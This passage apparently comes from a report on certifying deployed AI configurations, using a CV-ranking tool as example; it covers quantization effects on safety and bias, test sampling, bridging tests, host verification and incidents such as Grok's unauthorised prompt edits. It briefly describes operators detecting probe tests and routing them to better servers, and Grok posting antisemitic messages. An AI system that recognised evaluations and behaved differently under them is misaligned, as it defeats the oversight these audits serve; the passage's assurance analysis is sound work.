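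An earlier study, *Q-resafe* (2025), found the opposite. The 8-bit version of Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 39.1% of adversarial requests, up from 29.8%. That model dates from 2023, and the quantization and testing methods also differed, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. The newer results make 8 bits a reasonable candidate for a declared range, though a test is still needed.

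Individual answers can change even when the rate stays the same. In Kaya's 8-bit versions, 3% to 10% of the individual verdicts changed, in both directions. If the CV tool behaved similarly, switching to 8 bits might change the result for 6 to 20 of every 200 applicants without changing the accuracy figure in the documentation. A rejected applicant might reasonably object, but none of the three senses of transfer covers this problem.

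At 4 bits, overall rates also change, and not always for the worse. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 adversarially worded requests, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In a different test, Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% at 4 bits. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

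To find out why, Kaya tested random errors of the same size as the real rounding errors. These had almost no effect on average, but reversing the real errors reversed the shift. Another common 4-bit format left both affected models unchanged. The result therefore depends on exactly how the software rounded the weights. The CV tool's documentation would have to name the quantized file, because "4 bits" would not identify what the company had tested.

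Safety can also fall when accuracy barely changes. In nine of Kadadekar's 51 combinations, text quality fell by less than two points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* found the same pattern in medicine. Of the models tested, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best on one exam at 4 bits but lost the most on safety.

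Whether bias results carry over depends on the kind of test. *QuantiBias* (2026) compressed Qwen3.6-27B in steps from 16 bits to about one. The model's refusal rate stayed at 98%, and its accuracy on ambiguous multiple-choice bias questions stayed near 97%. But bias in its free-form text was already rising between 4 and 2 bits, before its general ability declined. The CV tool writes explanations of its rankings, so a multiple-choice test could miss bias in the text that recruiters would read.

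The effects of quantization also vary by language. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that quantization tended to increase bias more in languages other than English, at least on ambiguous questions, and that safety declined most clearly in Korean. A provider that compares its 16-bit and 4-bit versions only in English shouldn't assume that the result holds for employers in Greece or Finland.

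Most of these models have between 1 and 7 billion parameters, while the CV tool's model has 70 billion. Larger models may tolerate rounding better, but these experiments don't show that they do.

### Layers and requirements

Accuracy, bias, harmful output and security have separate entries because a change can leave one intact and damage another. Security means resistance to instructions hidden in documents or tool results. "For" and "against" refer to evidence that results carry over, and "none" means that none of these studies tested the combination. For guardrails, the evidence on bias comes from GPT-oss-120B. It scored perfectly with safeguards, so it also stopped failing the scenarios about discrimination and manipulation, although Qi and colleagues had designed the safeguards for other failures. For system prompts, the evidence on security is weak. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment,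 prompts about the priority of instructions raised the share of responses that appeared to follow that priority from 1.3% to 9.1%, but the judge saw only the response and couldn't tell whether the model had handled the conflict correctly.

| Layer | Accuracy | Bias | Harmful output | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | For, but only on the use of memories and between similar prompts | None | Mostly for on telling safe from unsafe requests; against on refusal rates | Weak evidence against |
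| Guardrails | For on voting answers, without published figures | Against | Against; the benefit varies greatly by model | Against |
| Tools and scaffolds | For with ReAct; against with map-reduce | For with ReAct; against with a critic or map-reduce | For with a critic; none on web search or email | None |
| Sampling settings | None | None | Against for single answers; little on overall rates | None |
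| Quantization to 8 bits | Mostly for | For on multiple-choice questions | Mostly for in recent studies; against in older models | None |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Mixed | For on multiple-choice questions in English; against in free text below 4 bits | Against; depends on the model and the exact file | None |

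## Can a few tested configurations stand for the rest?

The experiments on transfer mostly changed one layer at a time, but an employer gets all six layers at once. The maker of the CV tool offers 1,440 combinations of layer settings and wants to test about 40. It could look for the worst configurations, draw some at random, or make sure every pair of settings appears together in at least one test. Each method relies on a different assumption about the untested configurations.

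### How many trials one configuration needs

Suppose the company counts it as a failure when the tool mentions an applicant's pregnancy in explaining a ranking, and wants to show that this happens in fewer than 1% of shortlists. At 95% confidence, the formula Srivastava uses requires 299 trials without a failure. A simpler approximation at the same confidence is that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which gives 1% after 300 trials. This works because, if the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* reaches about 3.

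Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* accepts it for samples of more than 30, but tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The CV tool's testers would need to read the explanations carefully, because a hint about "family plans" is easy to miss.

At 300 trials each, testing every configuration would take 432,000 trials, and testing 40 would take 12,000. The trials have to be independent, so the company needs 300 different lists of applicants that resemble real ones. With the temperature close to zero, running one list 300 times gives nearly the same answer each time. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 30 of the 300 lists include someone returning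 from parental leave, the bound for those lists is 10%.

The company can reuse lists across configurations. With 300 lists for each of the ten job families, expert recruiters would have to agree on the right rankings for 3,000 instead of 12,000. But a gap in the lists would then go unnoticed in every configuration.

### One average or 40 results

A single failure rate for all 12,000 of the company's trials could be low even if one configuration fails often. If one of the 40 configurations fails 1% of the time and the others never fail, the expected result is three failures in 12,000 trials, or 0.025%. The average would stay under a 1% limit even if that configuration failed in 30% of its trials, because 30% divided by 40 is 0.75%.

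Spreading trials thinly across configurations causes the same problem. If 320 trials, eight per configuration, produce no failures, the company can bound the average failure rate at about 0.9%, but it can bound the rate for any single configuration only at 31%.

So the limit should apply to each configuration separately. With 300 trials, a configuration that fails 1% of the time will show at least one failure about 95% of the time. If the company wants 95% confidence in all 40 bounds at once, it needs 666 trials of each configuration without a failure, or 26,640 in total.

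A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good configurations. One that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300, so the rule would reject about ten of 40 such configurations. The company could instead allow one failure and run 473 trials, which gives the same 1% bound. It has to choose between the two rules before seeing any results.

### The worst case

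If the worst configuration passes, the milder ones should pass too. This reasoning works when engineers know which configuration is worst, as they do for fuel use within a family of cars. For the CV tool, the worst configuration depends on the requirement.

| Requirement | Probable worst case | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful or discriminatory explanations | Loosest guardrails | Lower precision makes some models more cautious and others less, so it is unclear which precision to test |
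| Accuracy | Strictest guardrails, 4 bits, *T* = 0.7 | The filters may remove irrelevant details and leave useful dates alone |
| Equal treatment | Loosest guardrails, *T* close to zero | The strictest filter might delete the words "parental leave" and leave an unexplained gap in the CV |
| Security | Loosest guardrails, web search with email | Some templates may resist hidden instructions less well than others |

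The company therefore needs at least one worst case for each requirement, and for equal treatment it should probably test both ends.

Other fields have the same conflict. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found this using 200 questions. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) scored replies under three system prompts separately for safety and for care, so a tester would have to decide which score mattered before picking the worst prompt.

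Even for a single requirement, combining the worst option in each layer may not produce the worst configuration. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports how neutral and security-minded wording in the system prompt and the user's prompt affected recall, the share of relevant cases that the model catches. Gemini 3 Flash scored 52.8% with neutral wording in both prompts. A security-minded user prompt alone raised this to 67.4%, and a security-minded system prompt alone raised it to 98.5%, but with both the score was 85.7%. An engineer who had tested each change separately would have expected the combination to score highest.

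In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much a worst-case test can miss. They gave four models questions about images, and distorted both the image and the wording of the question in five ways each, at four strengths, making 400 combinations per question. Two Qwen models failed at least one weaker combination on 11% to 14% of the questions where they had passed all 25 of the strongest combinations and every distortion applied alone. One reason may be that the software generated each strength separately, so a stronger misspelling could affect different words than a weaker one. The same could happen with guardrails if the strictest setting used a different classifier from the middle one.

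Software testers have a quick version of the worst-case method, in which they switch on as many options as possible in one test and as few as possible in another. Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, applied it to 135 known faults in 24 programs written in C, including Linux, and found 78% to 80% of them. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, applied it to JHipster, a program that writes the code for web applications, and found an average of only 0.67 out of six faults. More than half of the faults in the C programs depended on a single option, while every fault in JHipster required a combination. The CV tool's layers are mostly choices between alternatives, such as one template or another, so it isn't clear what switching on as many options as possible would mean.

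### A random sample

Assessors who select configurations at random don't need a theory about where faults occur. They need only know the chance of selecting each configuration in the range, and use tests that detect any bad configuration they select.

The rule of three works here too, with configurations in place of trials. If the company draws 40 of the 1,440 configurations at random and all of them pass, up to about 7% of the range, or roughly 100 configurations, could still be bad, at 95% confidence. To reduce the bound to 1%, the company would need to test about 300 configurations, which would take 90,000 trials at 300 trials each.

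The percentage hardly depends on the size of the range. Testing 40 randomly drawn configurations and finding none bad would give the same 7% bound for the declared range with its menu of criteria, but 7% of those 6.6 million configurations is more than 450,000. The bound improves faster only when the sample includes a large part of the range. If the company tested a random 720 of the 1,440 and found none bad, it could be 95% confident that no more than four of the others were bad.

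The company also has to decide whether to draw from a list of all configurations, each with the same chance, or from recent vacancies. The first method describes the range of configurations. The second selects popular configurations more often, so the result describes what applicants face. That seems more useful for protecting applicants, but a configuration that only one employer uses could go untested for years, even though that employer's applicants have the same rights as everyone else's.

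A random draw is also hard to manipulate if someone outside the company makes it after the company has fixed the range. The company can't then prepare 40 configurations and neglect the rest.

### Every pair of settings

Random samples can miss specific combinations. The nursing template appears with web search in 36 of the 1,440 configurations, and a random sample of 40 has about a 36% chance of including none of them. Combinatorial testing prevents this by using a covering array, a list of configurations in which every pair of settings appears together at least once.

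The CV tool's six layers contain 217 such pairs, and each test covers 15. The company needs at least 40 tests because the ten templates and four tool sets form 40 pairs, and each test can include only one of them. The other four layers have so few options that all the remaining pairs fit into the same 40 tests. *How Low Can We Go?* (2025) uses the same reasoning to find the smallest possible set of tests for much larger systems.

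Covering pairs makes sense if most failures depend on one or two settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, reports data on this from several kinds of software. The table shows the percentage of failures that testers could trigger by choosing values for at most the given number of variables, which may be settings or inputs.

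| Software | One | Two | Three | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA scientific database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 |

Testing all pairs of variables would have caught nearly all the failures in the medical devices, but would have missed 38% of those in network security. Kuhn and colleagues therefore consider pairwise testing insufficient for critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that covering all combinations of four to six variables gives very strong assurance, but doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

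Figures from research on configurable software are broadly similar to these. In Medeiros and colleagues' corpus, 83% of the faults involved one or two options and fewer than 5% involved more than four, though a few required six or seven. Testing every pair of options caught more than 92% of the faults.

Halin and colleagues could check the method against the full truth, because they ran all 26,256 configurations of JHipster. This took 80 machines four nights, after eight person-months of preparation. Nearly 36% of the configurations failed, and six faults explained almost all of the failures. Five of the faults involved two options and one involved four. The different ways of choosing configurations did as follows:

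| Selection | Configurations | Faults found, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' own "representative" set | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.7 on average |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 on average |
| Every pair | 41 | 5 |
| Every combination of three | 126 | 6 |

The result for the developers' set is the most worrying one for a company that assesses itself. The developers knew the product well and had used those 12 configurations at every update, but 12 random ones would have been better. Covering pairs of options was only slightly better than drawing 41 configurations at random, because most of the faults affected hundreds or thousands of configurations. Covering pairs matters more for rare faults, such as the one pair of options that broke only 128 configurations. A random draw of 41 would have had about an 18% chance of including any of those.

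For the CV tool, 40 tests leave at least 370 of the 978 combinations of three settings uncovered. Suppose the ranking goes wrong only when the nursing template, web search and 4-bit precision occur together. The 40 tests need to include the nursing template with web search only once, and that test has a one-in-three chance of running at 4-bit precision. Covering every combination of settings from three layers would take at least 120 tests, and from four layers at least 360. Six-way coverage would mean testing all 1,440 configurations, since the tool has six layers. Combinatorial testing saves the most tests for products with many settings that have few options each. For 34 on-off switches, which allow 17 billion configurations, Kuhn and colleagues cover every combination of three settings with 33 tests.

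The menu of criteria in the declared range is closer to that case. Any two of the 20 criteria can appear together, each marked essential or desirable, which makes 760 pairs. Each vacancy uses three criteria and covers three pairs, so the company would need at least 254 tests. That is many more than 40 but still feasible, and the tests would reveal whether the model mishandles, say, "forklift licence" whenever "night shifts" is essential.

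### Is the same true of AI systems?

Nobody seems to have published a table like NIST's for deployed AI systems. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), testers have started to use combinatorial methods on language models. But *TestifAI* (2026), which covers testing deep learning systems, describes the idea that only a few variables cause most failures as an assumption of the method.

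The best available explanation for NIST's figures is that programmers usually write conditional statements with only one or two variables. Kuhn and colleagues found this in 94% of 7,685 conditional statements from aircraft software. A fault inside such a statement appears whenever those variables have particular values. A language model doesn't process its prompt through statements like these, and any word in the template or the CV can influence the score of any token. There is therefore less reason to expect its failures to depend on just two settings.

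The filters, tool connections and inference engine around the model are ordinary software, so NIST's findings are more likely to hold there. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) attributes 242 bugs, 23% of those studied, to configuration. One of them produced wrong output when a model converted at 8-bit precision ran on an engine set to a 16-bit format. Testing every pair of precision and engine settings should catch a bug like that. However, the study groups faults in single settings with faults in combinations of settings in one category of 105 bugs, so its figures don't show how many settings a typical fault involves.

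Wan and Wang's experiment gives the closest evidence about the model itself. They treated the kind and strength of each distortion as four variables and built arrays of 25 tests that covered every pair of values. For the Qwen models, these arrays found only 53% to 57% of the questions that the models failed under at least one combination. Testing the strongest distortions first found 65% to 68%. The best order, learned from failures in other models, found about 80% with the same number of tests.

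Those tests distorted the inputs but did not vary the deployment settings, and they used small models, so the percentages may not apply to the CV tool. The results still suggest that covering pairs protects less against faults in the model than against faults in the code around it. They also give the company a reason to keep its old test results, since combinations that failed in last year's version are good candidates for this year's tests.

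A covering array also includes only the variables that somebody has listed. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, note that combinatorial tests can find bugs with indirect causes only if those causes are present during the test. Server load is one such cause for language models, because a model's answer can depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch, according to Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. If the company runs all 40 tests at night on an idle server, it will miss any problem that occurs only when the server is busy.

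For the CV tool, it would be reasonable to start with the 40 configurations that cover every pair, add the suspected worst cases for each requirement, and let an outsider draw 20 more at random. If the random ones revealed a fault the others had missed, the company would know that its assumptions were wrong and that it should test combinations of three.

### Bridging tests

After these tests, an employer may ask for a configuration that nobody has run. The company can link it to a tested one with a bridging test, a short comparison that covers only the properties the change might affect. For example, if the company has fully tested the nursing template at 16 bits with vLLM and now wants to offer it at 8 bits, it can run a bridging test between the two.

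1. The company sets a margin *m*, the largest drop in accuracy that it will accept.
2. It runs both configurations on the same lists of applicants.
3. It counts the lists that only the old configuration got right (*b*) and those that only the new one got right (*c*). With *n* lists, the change in accuracy is (*c* − *b*)/*n*.
4. It calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change and accepts the new configuration only if the lower end is above −*m*.

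The company should not treat "no significant difference" as a pass. Suppose that, out of 1,000 lists, only the old configuration gets 60 right (*b*) and only the new one gets 45 right (*c*), so accuracy has fallen by 1.5 points. The test that Kübler and colleagues recommend for detecting a drop gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, which most researchers would not call significant. But the 90% interval runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.2, so the new configuration fails a bridging test that must rule out a loss of three points or more.

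The number of lists depends on *d*, the share on which exactly one of the two configurations is right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*².

The first number sets the confidence level at 95% for a one-sided test, and the second gives an 80% chance of passing if the two configurations are equally accurate. Singh found a median *d* of 12% across 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In Kaya's 8-bit tests, between 3% and 10% of the verdicts changed.

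| Share of lists with different results | Margin of 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,855 | 464 | 207 |
| 10% | 6,183 | 1,546 | 687 |
| 12% | 7,420 | 1,855 | 825 |

These sample sizes are right if the company only needs to show that the new configuration is not worse. Singh also uses them for full equivalence, which requires two one-sided tests, one in each direction. Each test has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that both pass is only about 60%. Raising that to 80% would require increasing the middle figure in the last row from 1,855 to about 2,570. The table also assumes that true accuracy hasn't changed. If the new configuration is truly one point worse, only two points of a three-point margin remain, and the company needs the numbers in the two-point column.

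The margin should come from the requirement, so a three-point margin would be too wide for a configuration only two points above its declared limit. The company also has to set the margin before it sees the results, as Gringras did with the two-point margin for scaffolds. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a three-point margin on 542 programming tasks but acknowledges that it was chosen after the data were in. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

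Small drops can add up across bridges, as they can across prompt edits, so each bridge should lead back to a fully tested configuration.

A bridging test is also a poor way to control rare failures. With a three-point margin, the share of explanations that mention pregnancy could rise from zero to nearly 3%, so the company still needs 300 clean trials of the new configuration for that requirement. The company also can't use a bridging test to approve the email tool, because the tested configuration sent no emails to compare.

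## Can anyone tell whether the running system is the certified one?

A bridging test compares two configurations that the company knows about. But a careless edit, a server operator's decision or old code can also change a configuration without the company noticing. Since 2025, several AI companies have described such changes in their own products. None of these products was a certified high-risk system, so any claim about which kind of certificate would have covered each change is hypothetical.

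### Changes that users noticed first

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited its system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the edit unauthorised in a statement included in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The edit bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to block unreviewed edits, publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and have a team watch for incidents around the clock. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

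On 7 July, an update to code upstream of Grok brought back instructions that xAI had retired, and the chatbot posted antisemitic messages praising Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update*. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk described spending hours on the system prompt and complained of "too much garbage" at the foundation model level. No test of the weights would have helped if the old instructions were the whole cause, but if the model was also at fault, as Musk suggested, a thorough assessment of it might have found the tendency beforehand.

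Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025 were accidents in the serving setup. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

- An error in routing requests by context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some answers from three models between 25 August and 2 September.
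- A hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code for those chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates a fault in Sonnet 4, evidently the first of several, from 5 August to 4 September. According to the postmortem quoted by Willison (2025), the company's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. In the log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

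Much the same happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times, then reversed this after 34 days because users preferred better answers. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful for 15 days. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. Several weeks of tests had found no problem, but a broader set then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line after four days.

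The second of these changes got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments, one of them on servers that only staff used, made its effect harder to reproduce. Anthropic therefore wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have. It will also test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model.

The first public notice of a fault may give very little detail. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported a potential problem in three API services but gave no cause. A firm whose product ran on that model could not have told from this notice whether its own test results still applied.

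None of the changes that xAI and Anthropic explained altered the weights, so a model assessment would have remained valid throughout and been no help. The table applies the other three kinds of certificate to these changes.

| Change | Exact configuration | Declared range | Control of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Void | Outside any sensible range | Breached, because the edit bypassed review |
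| Grok's upstream code, July 2025 | Void, if it covered that code | Outside | Covered, if the update went through the approved procedure |
| Anthropic's routing error | Void for the misrouted requests | Outside, unless the range included both groups of servers | Covered, though the checks missed it |
| Anthropic's compiler bug | Perhaps still valid, if the listed versions matched | Perhaps still valid | Covered, though the checks missed it |
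| Claude Code's reasoning effort | Void, unless medium effort had its own certificate | Covered, since users could already choose medium | Covered |
| Claude Code's deletion bug | Void | Outside, because the software did not do what the company had declared | Covered, though the checks missed it |
| Claude Code's length limit | Void | Covered only if the range allowed such edits | Covered, after weeks of tests |

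A certificate for one exact configuration would have lapsed most often, but a lapse helps only once someone discovers it. A certificate for the company's change control process would have stayed valid through most of these failures, including a prompt edit that did real damage even though the company had followed its procedure.

Users could notice these faults because they read Grok's posts or worked with Claude all day. An applicant sees only one result from the CV tool, usually without an explanation, and a recruiter doesn't know what the right ranking would have been. The tool could mark down returning parents for a year without producing a complaint that anyone could trace to a configuration, so its maker needs deliberate checks.

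### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Sending the tool the same CVs every night and comparing the answers word for word to check for changes would raise false alarms even if nothing had changed.

Random sampling is one reason answers vary, but they can also vary near temperature zero, because of the same rounding that makes inference engines disagree. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Real systems keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers for every score. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of that batch can change the order of the additions. The same CV can therefore get a slightly different score when the server is busier.

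If that reverses two nearly tied tokens, the rest of the answer follows from the new one. If there were a 0.1% chance of this at each token, an explanation of 500 tokens would differ from the earlier one with a probability of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Kaya got identical text from repeated runs, but in a controlled experiment rather than on a shared commercial server. Some inference software can keep the order of additions fixed, though this usually makes it slower. A customer who rents a model through an API normally can't require a fixed order.

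A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the system has changed. The company has to measure how much answers vary when the system stays the same, then check whether tonight's answers differ by more than that.

### Do different hosts serve the same model?

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this question into a statistical test. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies host copies that customers use through an API. A host may store the weights at lower precision to save money, add a hidden watermark to the text or make a mistake in the settings, and customers can't see any of this.

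The test is a two-sample test, because it compares one set of answers from the original weights with another set from the host, using the same prompts and settings. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token. Let *S*(*R*,*R*) be the average similarity between pairs of reference answers, *S*(*H*,*H*) the average between pairs of the host's answers, and *S*(*R*,*H*) the average between a reference answer and a host's answer. The distance is

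*D* = *S*(*R*,*R*) + *S*(*H*,*H*) − 2 × *S*(*R*,*H*).

Suppose two reference answers match at 30 of 50 positions on average, and so do two of the host's answers. If the host runs the same model, a reference answer and a host answer should also match at about 30 positions on average, making *D* close to 0. If they match at only 25, *D* is 10.

To check whether chance could explain a distance of 10, the tester can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two new groups, and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a distance that large, the tester concludes that the two systems differ.

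In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model altered by watermarking or lower numerical precision. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data were code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

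Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (combinations of a host and a model) in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints served something different from Meta's weights. At a 5% error rate, one or two false alarms would be normal among 31 endpoints that all served the original weights, so chance can't explain eleven. Some endpoints differed more from the original than a completely different model would have.

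The text of an answer can change without the answer getting worse. The formula allows other measures of similarity, so the CV company could compare which applicants reach the shortlist instead of tokens. That would be more relevant, but it would miss changes that affect only the explanations. If the company can't obtain the weights, it can use earlier answers from the same API as the reference. An assessor could store 250 of these answers with the certificate.

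Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, checks hosts more practically. Its first verifier focused on how well a hosted model calls tools. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it sends the host a fixed set of prompts and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. In the results for Kimi K2 Thinking in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, dated 15 November 2025, the official service made 1,958 tool calls, its faster "Turbo" version made 1,984, and the host Fireworks made 1,703, 13% fewer than the official service. All of these calls had the correct format, so checking the format alone would have found no difference.

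Two systems with the same weights and inference engine can behave differently because of something as small as an outdated template, the file that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, vLLM's account of debugging Kimi K2 on its inference engine, recommends using only copies of the model with updated templates.

Moonshot released a broader set of checks with its later model, Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many strange benchmark results came from wrong sampling settings, so the company began to enforce the right ones in its own API. It still found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. The new checks cover settings, images, tool calls, programming and long answers, which can reveal faults that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers, or 240 processor-hours.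 This costs far more than a one-dollar audit, but it measures what the hosted model can still do.

These results need some caution because Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests and uses its own service as the standard. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) advertises that an independent test also favoured the company's API. In a certification scheme, someone with no product to sell would need to hold the reference answers.

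### What each kind of proof covers

Tests of behaviour are one of six ways to connect a running system with its certificate.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Which release the operator meant to run | Changes made under the same name |
| Hash of the configuration file | That the file is the same to the last character | Whether the software used the file, and which weights sit behind an API |
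| Logs | Which settings the software recorded for each request | Anything it didn't record, or recorded wrongly |
| Published system prompt | The wording, which outsiders can read and criticise | Whether that wording is in use, and what other code adds to it |
| Hardware attestation | That a particular machine loaded particular software | Bugs in that software, and requests that went to other machines |
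| Repeated probe tests | Whether behaviour on the test inputs has shifted | Small or rare changes, and the cause of any shift |

Checking a version identifier takes the least effort, but a product can have several versions in use at once. In July 2026 a developer updated the GPT-5.6 instructions bundled with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Users of the stable release still had the old instructions, according to sayan-oai's *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, so "GPT-5.6 in Codex" then described at least two configurations. An identifier for the CV tool would need to include the template, the filters and the engine as well as the model.

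A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, such as the 64 characters produced by the common SHA-256 method. Changing even one comma in a template changes the hash. The company could put the hash of its configuration file in the declaration of conformity, and an employer's software could compare it every morning with the hash of the current file. But if the company rents its model from a supplier, the file identifies the model only by name, so the supplier could reduce the model's precision from 16 bits to 4 without changing the hash. Grok's July fault suggests another gap, since a prompt file can pass the check while other code adds instructions to the prompt.

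Hardware attestation can close part of the first gap. Some server chips contain a secret key from the manufacturer. When the machine starts, it calculates hashes of the software it loads, and of the weights if the operator configures this. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number from the checker, so nobody can reuse an old report. The checker then compares the hashes with those of the assessed version. To confirm that an answer came from that machine, the checker also needs the encrypted connection to end inside the hashed software. Even then, attestation would not have caught Anthropic's compiler bug, because the chip would have correctly confirmed that the faulty program was running.

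Of the six, only probe tests could have caught the compiler bug, though Anthropic's experience shows that they have to be sensitive. By the formula for bridging tests, the company would need about 690 lists for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop in accuracy if one list in ten came out differently. A nightly test with a 5% false-positive rate would also raise about 18 false alarms a year, so the company should use a stricter limit or confirm each alarm with fresh lists.

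The company also has to find out whether its checks work. Srivastava recommends testing safeguards with deliberate failures, including failure of the monitor itself. The CV company could move a test server to 4-bit precision without telling the monitoring team and see whether anyone noticed. Srivastava's register of evidence can't replace such checks, because it responds to changes somebody has reported, and its list of components doesn't include inference engines or numerical precision.

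### Trade secrets and changing routes

Providers will object that their prompts and filter rules are trade secrets. The CV company also has a better reason to keep its templates private, because applicants who could read the ranking criteria would write their CVs to match.

The company can answer much of this objection by publishing a hash of the file and showing the file itself only to an assessor or an authority, who can confirm that the two match. It should add a random string to the file before hashing it, since an outsider could otherwise guess the contents of a short file and check each guess against the hash. An employer would then be able to see that something had changed but not what, which is enough to prompt a question to the vendor. xAI went further and published Grok's prompts, but doing so is less risky for a public chatbot than for a tool that people have a strong motive to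 manipulate.

A harder objection is that many services no longer have a single running system. A router may send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model, move traffic between types of chip, or try a new version on a few customers. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and InfoQ quotes the company as saying it holds them to strict equivalence standards. An assessor can treat the router as part of the configuration, list every model and server type it may choose, and test each separately.

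Probes sent through the router can easily miss a fault on one server. If 16% of requests reach a faulty server and accuracy there falls by ten points, average accuracy falls by only 1.6 points. The distance *D* shrinks more, to under 3% (0.16²) of its value for the faulty server alone. The provider can avoid this by recording which server handled each probe and comparing the servers. An outside tester usually can't do this unless the API reports which server handled each request.

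A dishonest operator could also recognise the probes and send them to the best server, much as software in Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory tests. Fixed public prompts like Moonshot's make this easier. Probes for the CV tool should therefore look like ordinary applications, change regularly and come from ordinary customer accounts.

### What authorities can obtain

From December 2027, the CV tool will have to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, but it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification. A log without the prompt version could hardly reveal a modification, so there is a good argument that Article 12 requires logs to include it. This requirement isn't explicit, however, and a provider might record only the time, the user and the result.

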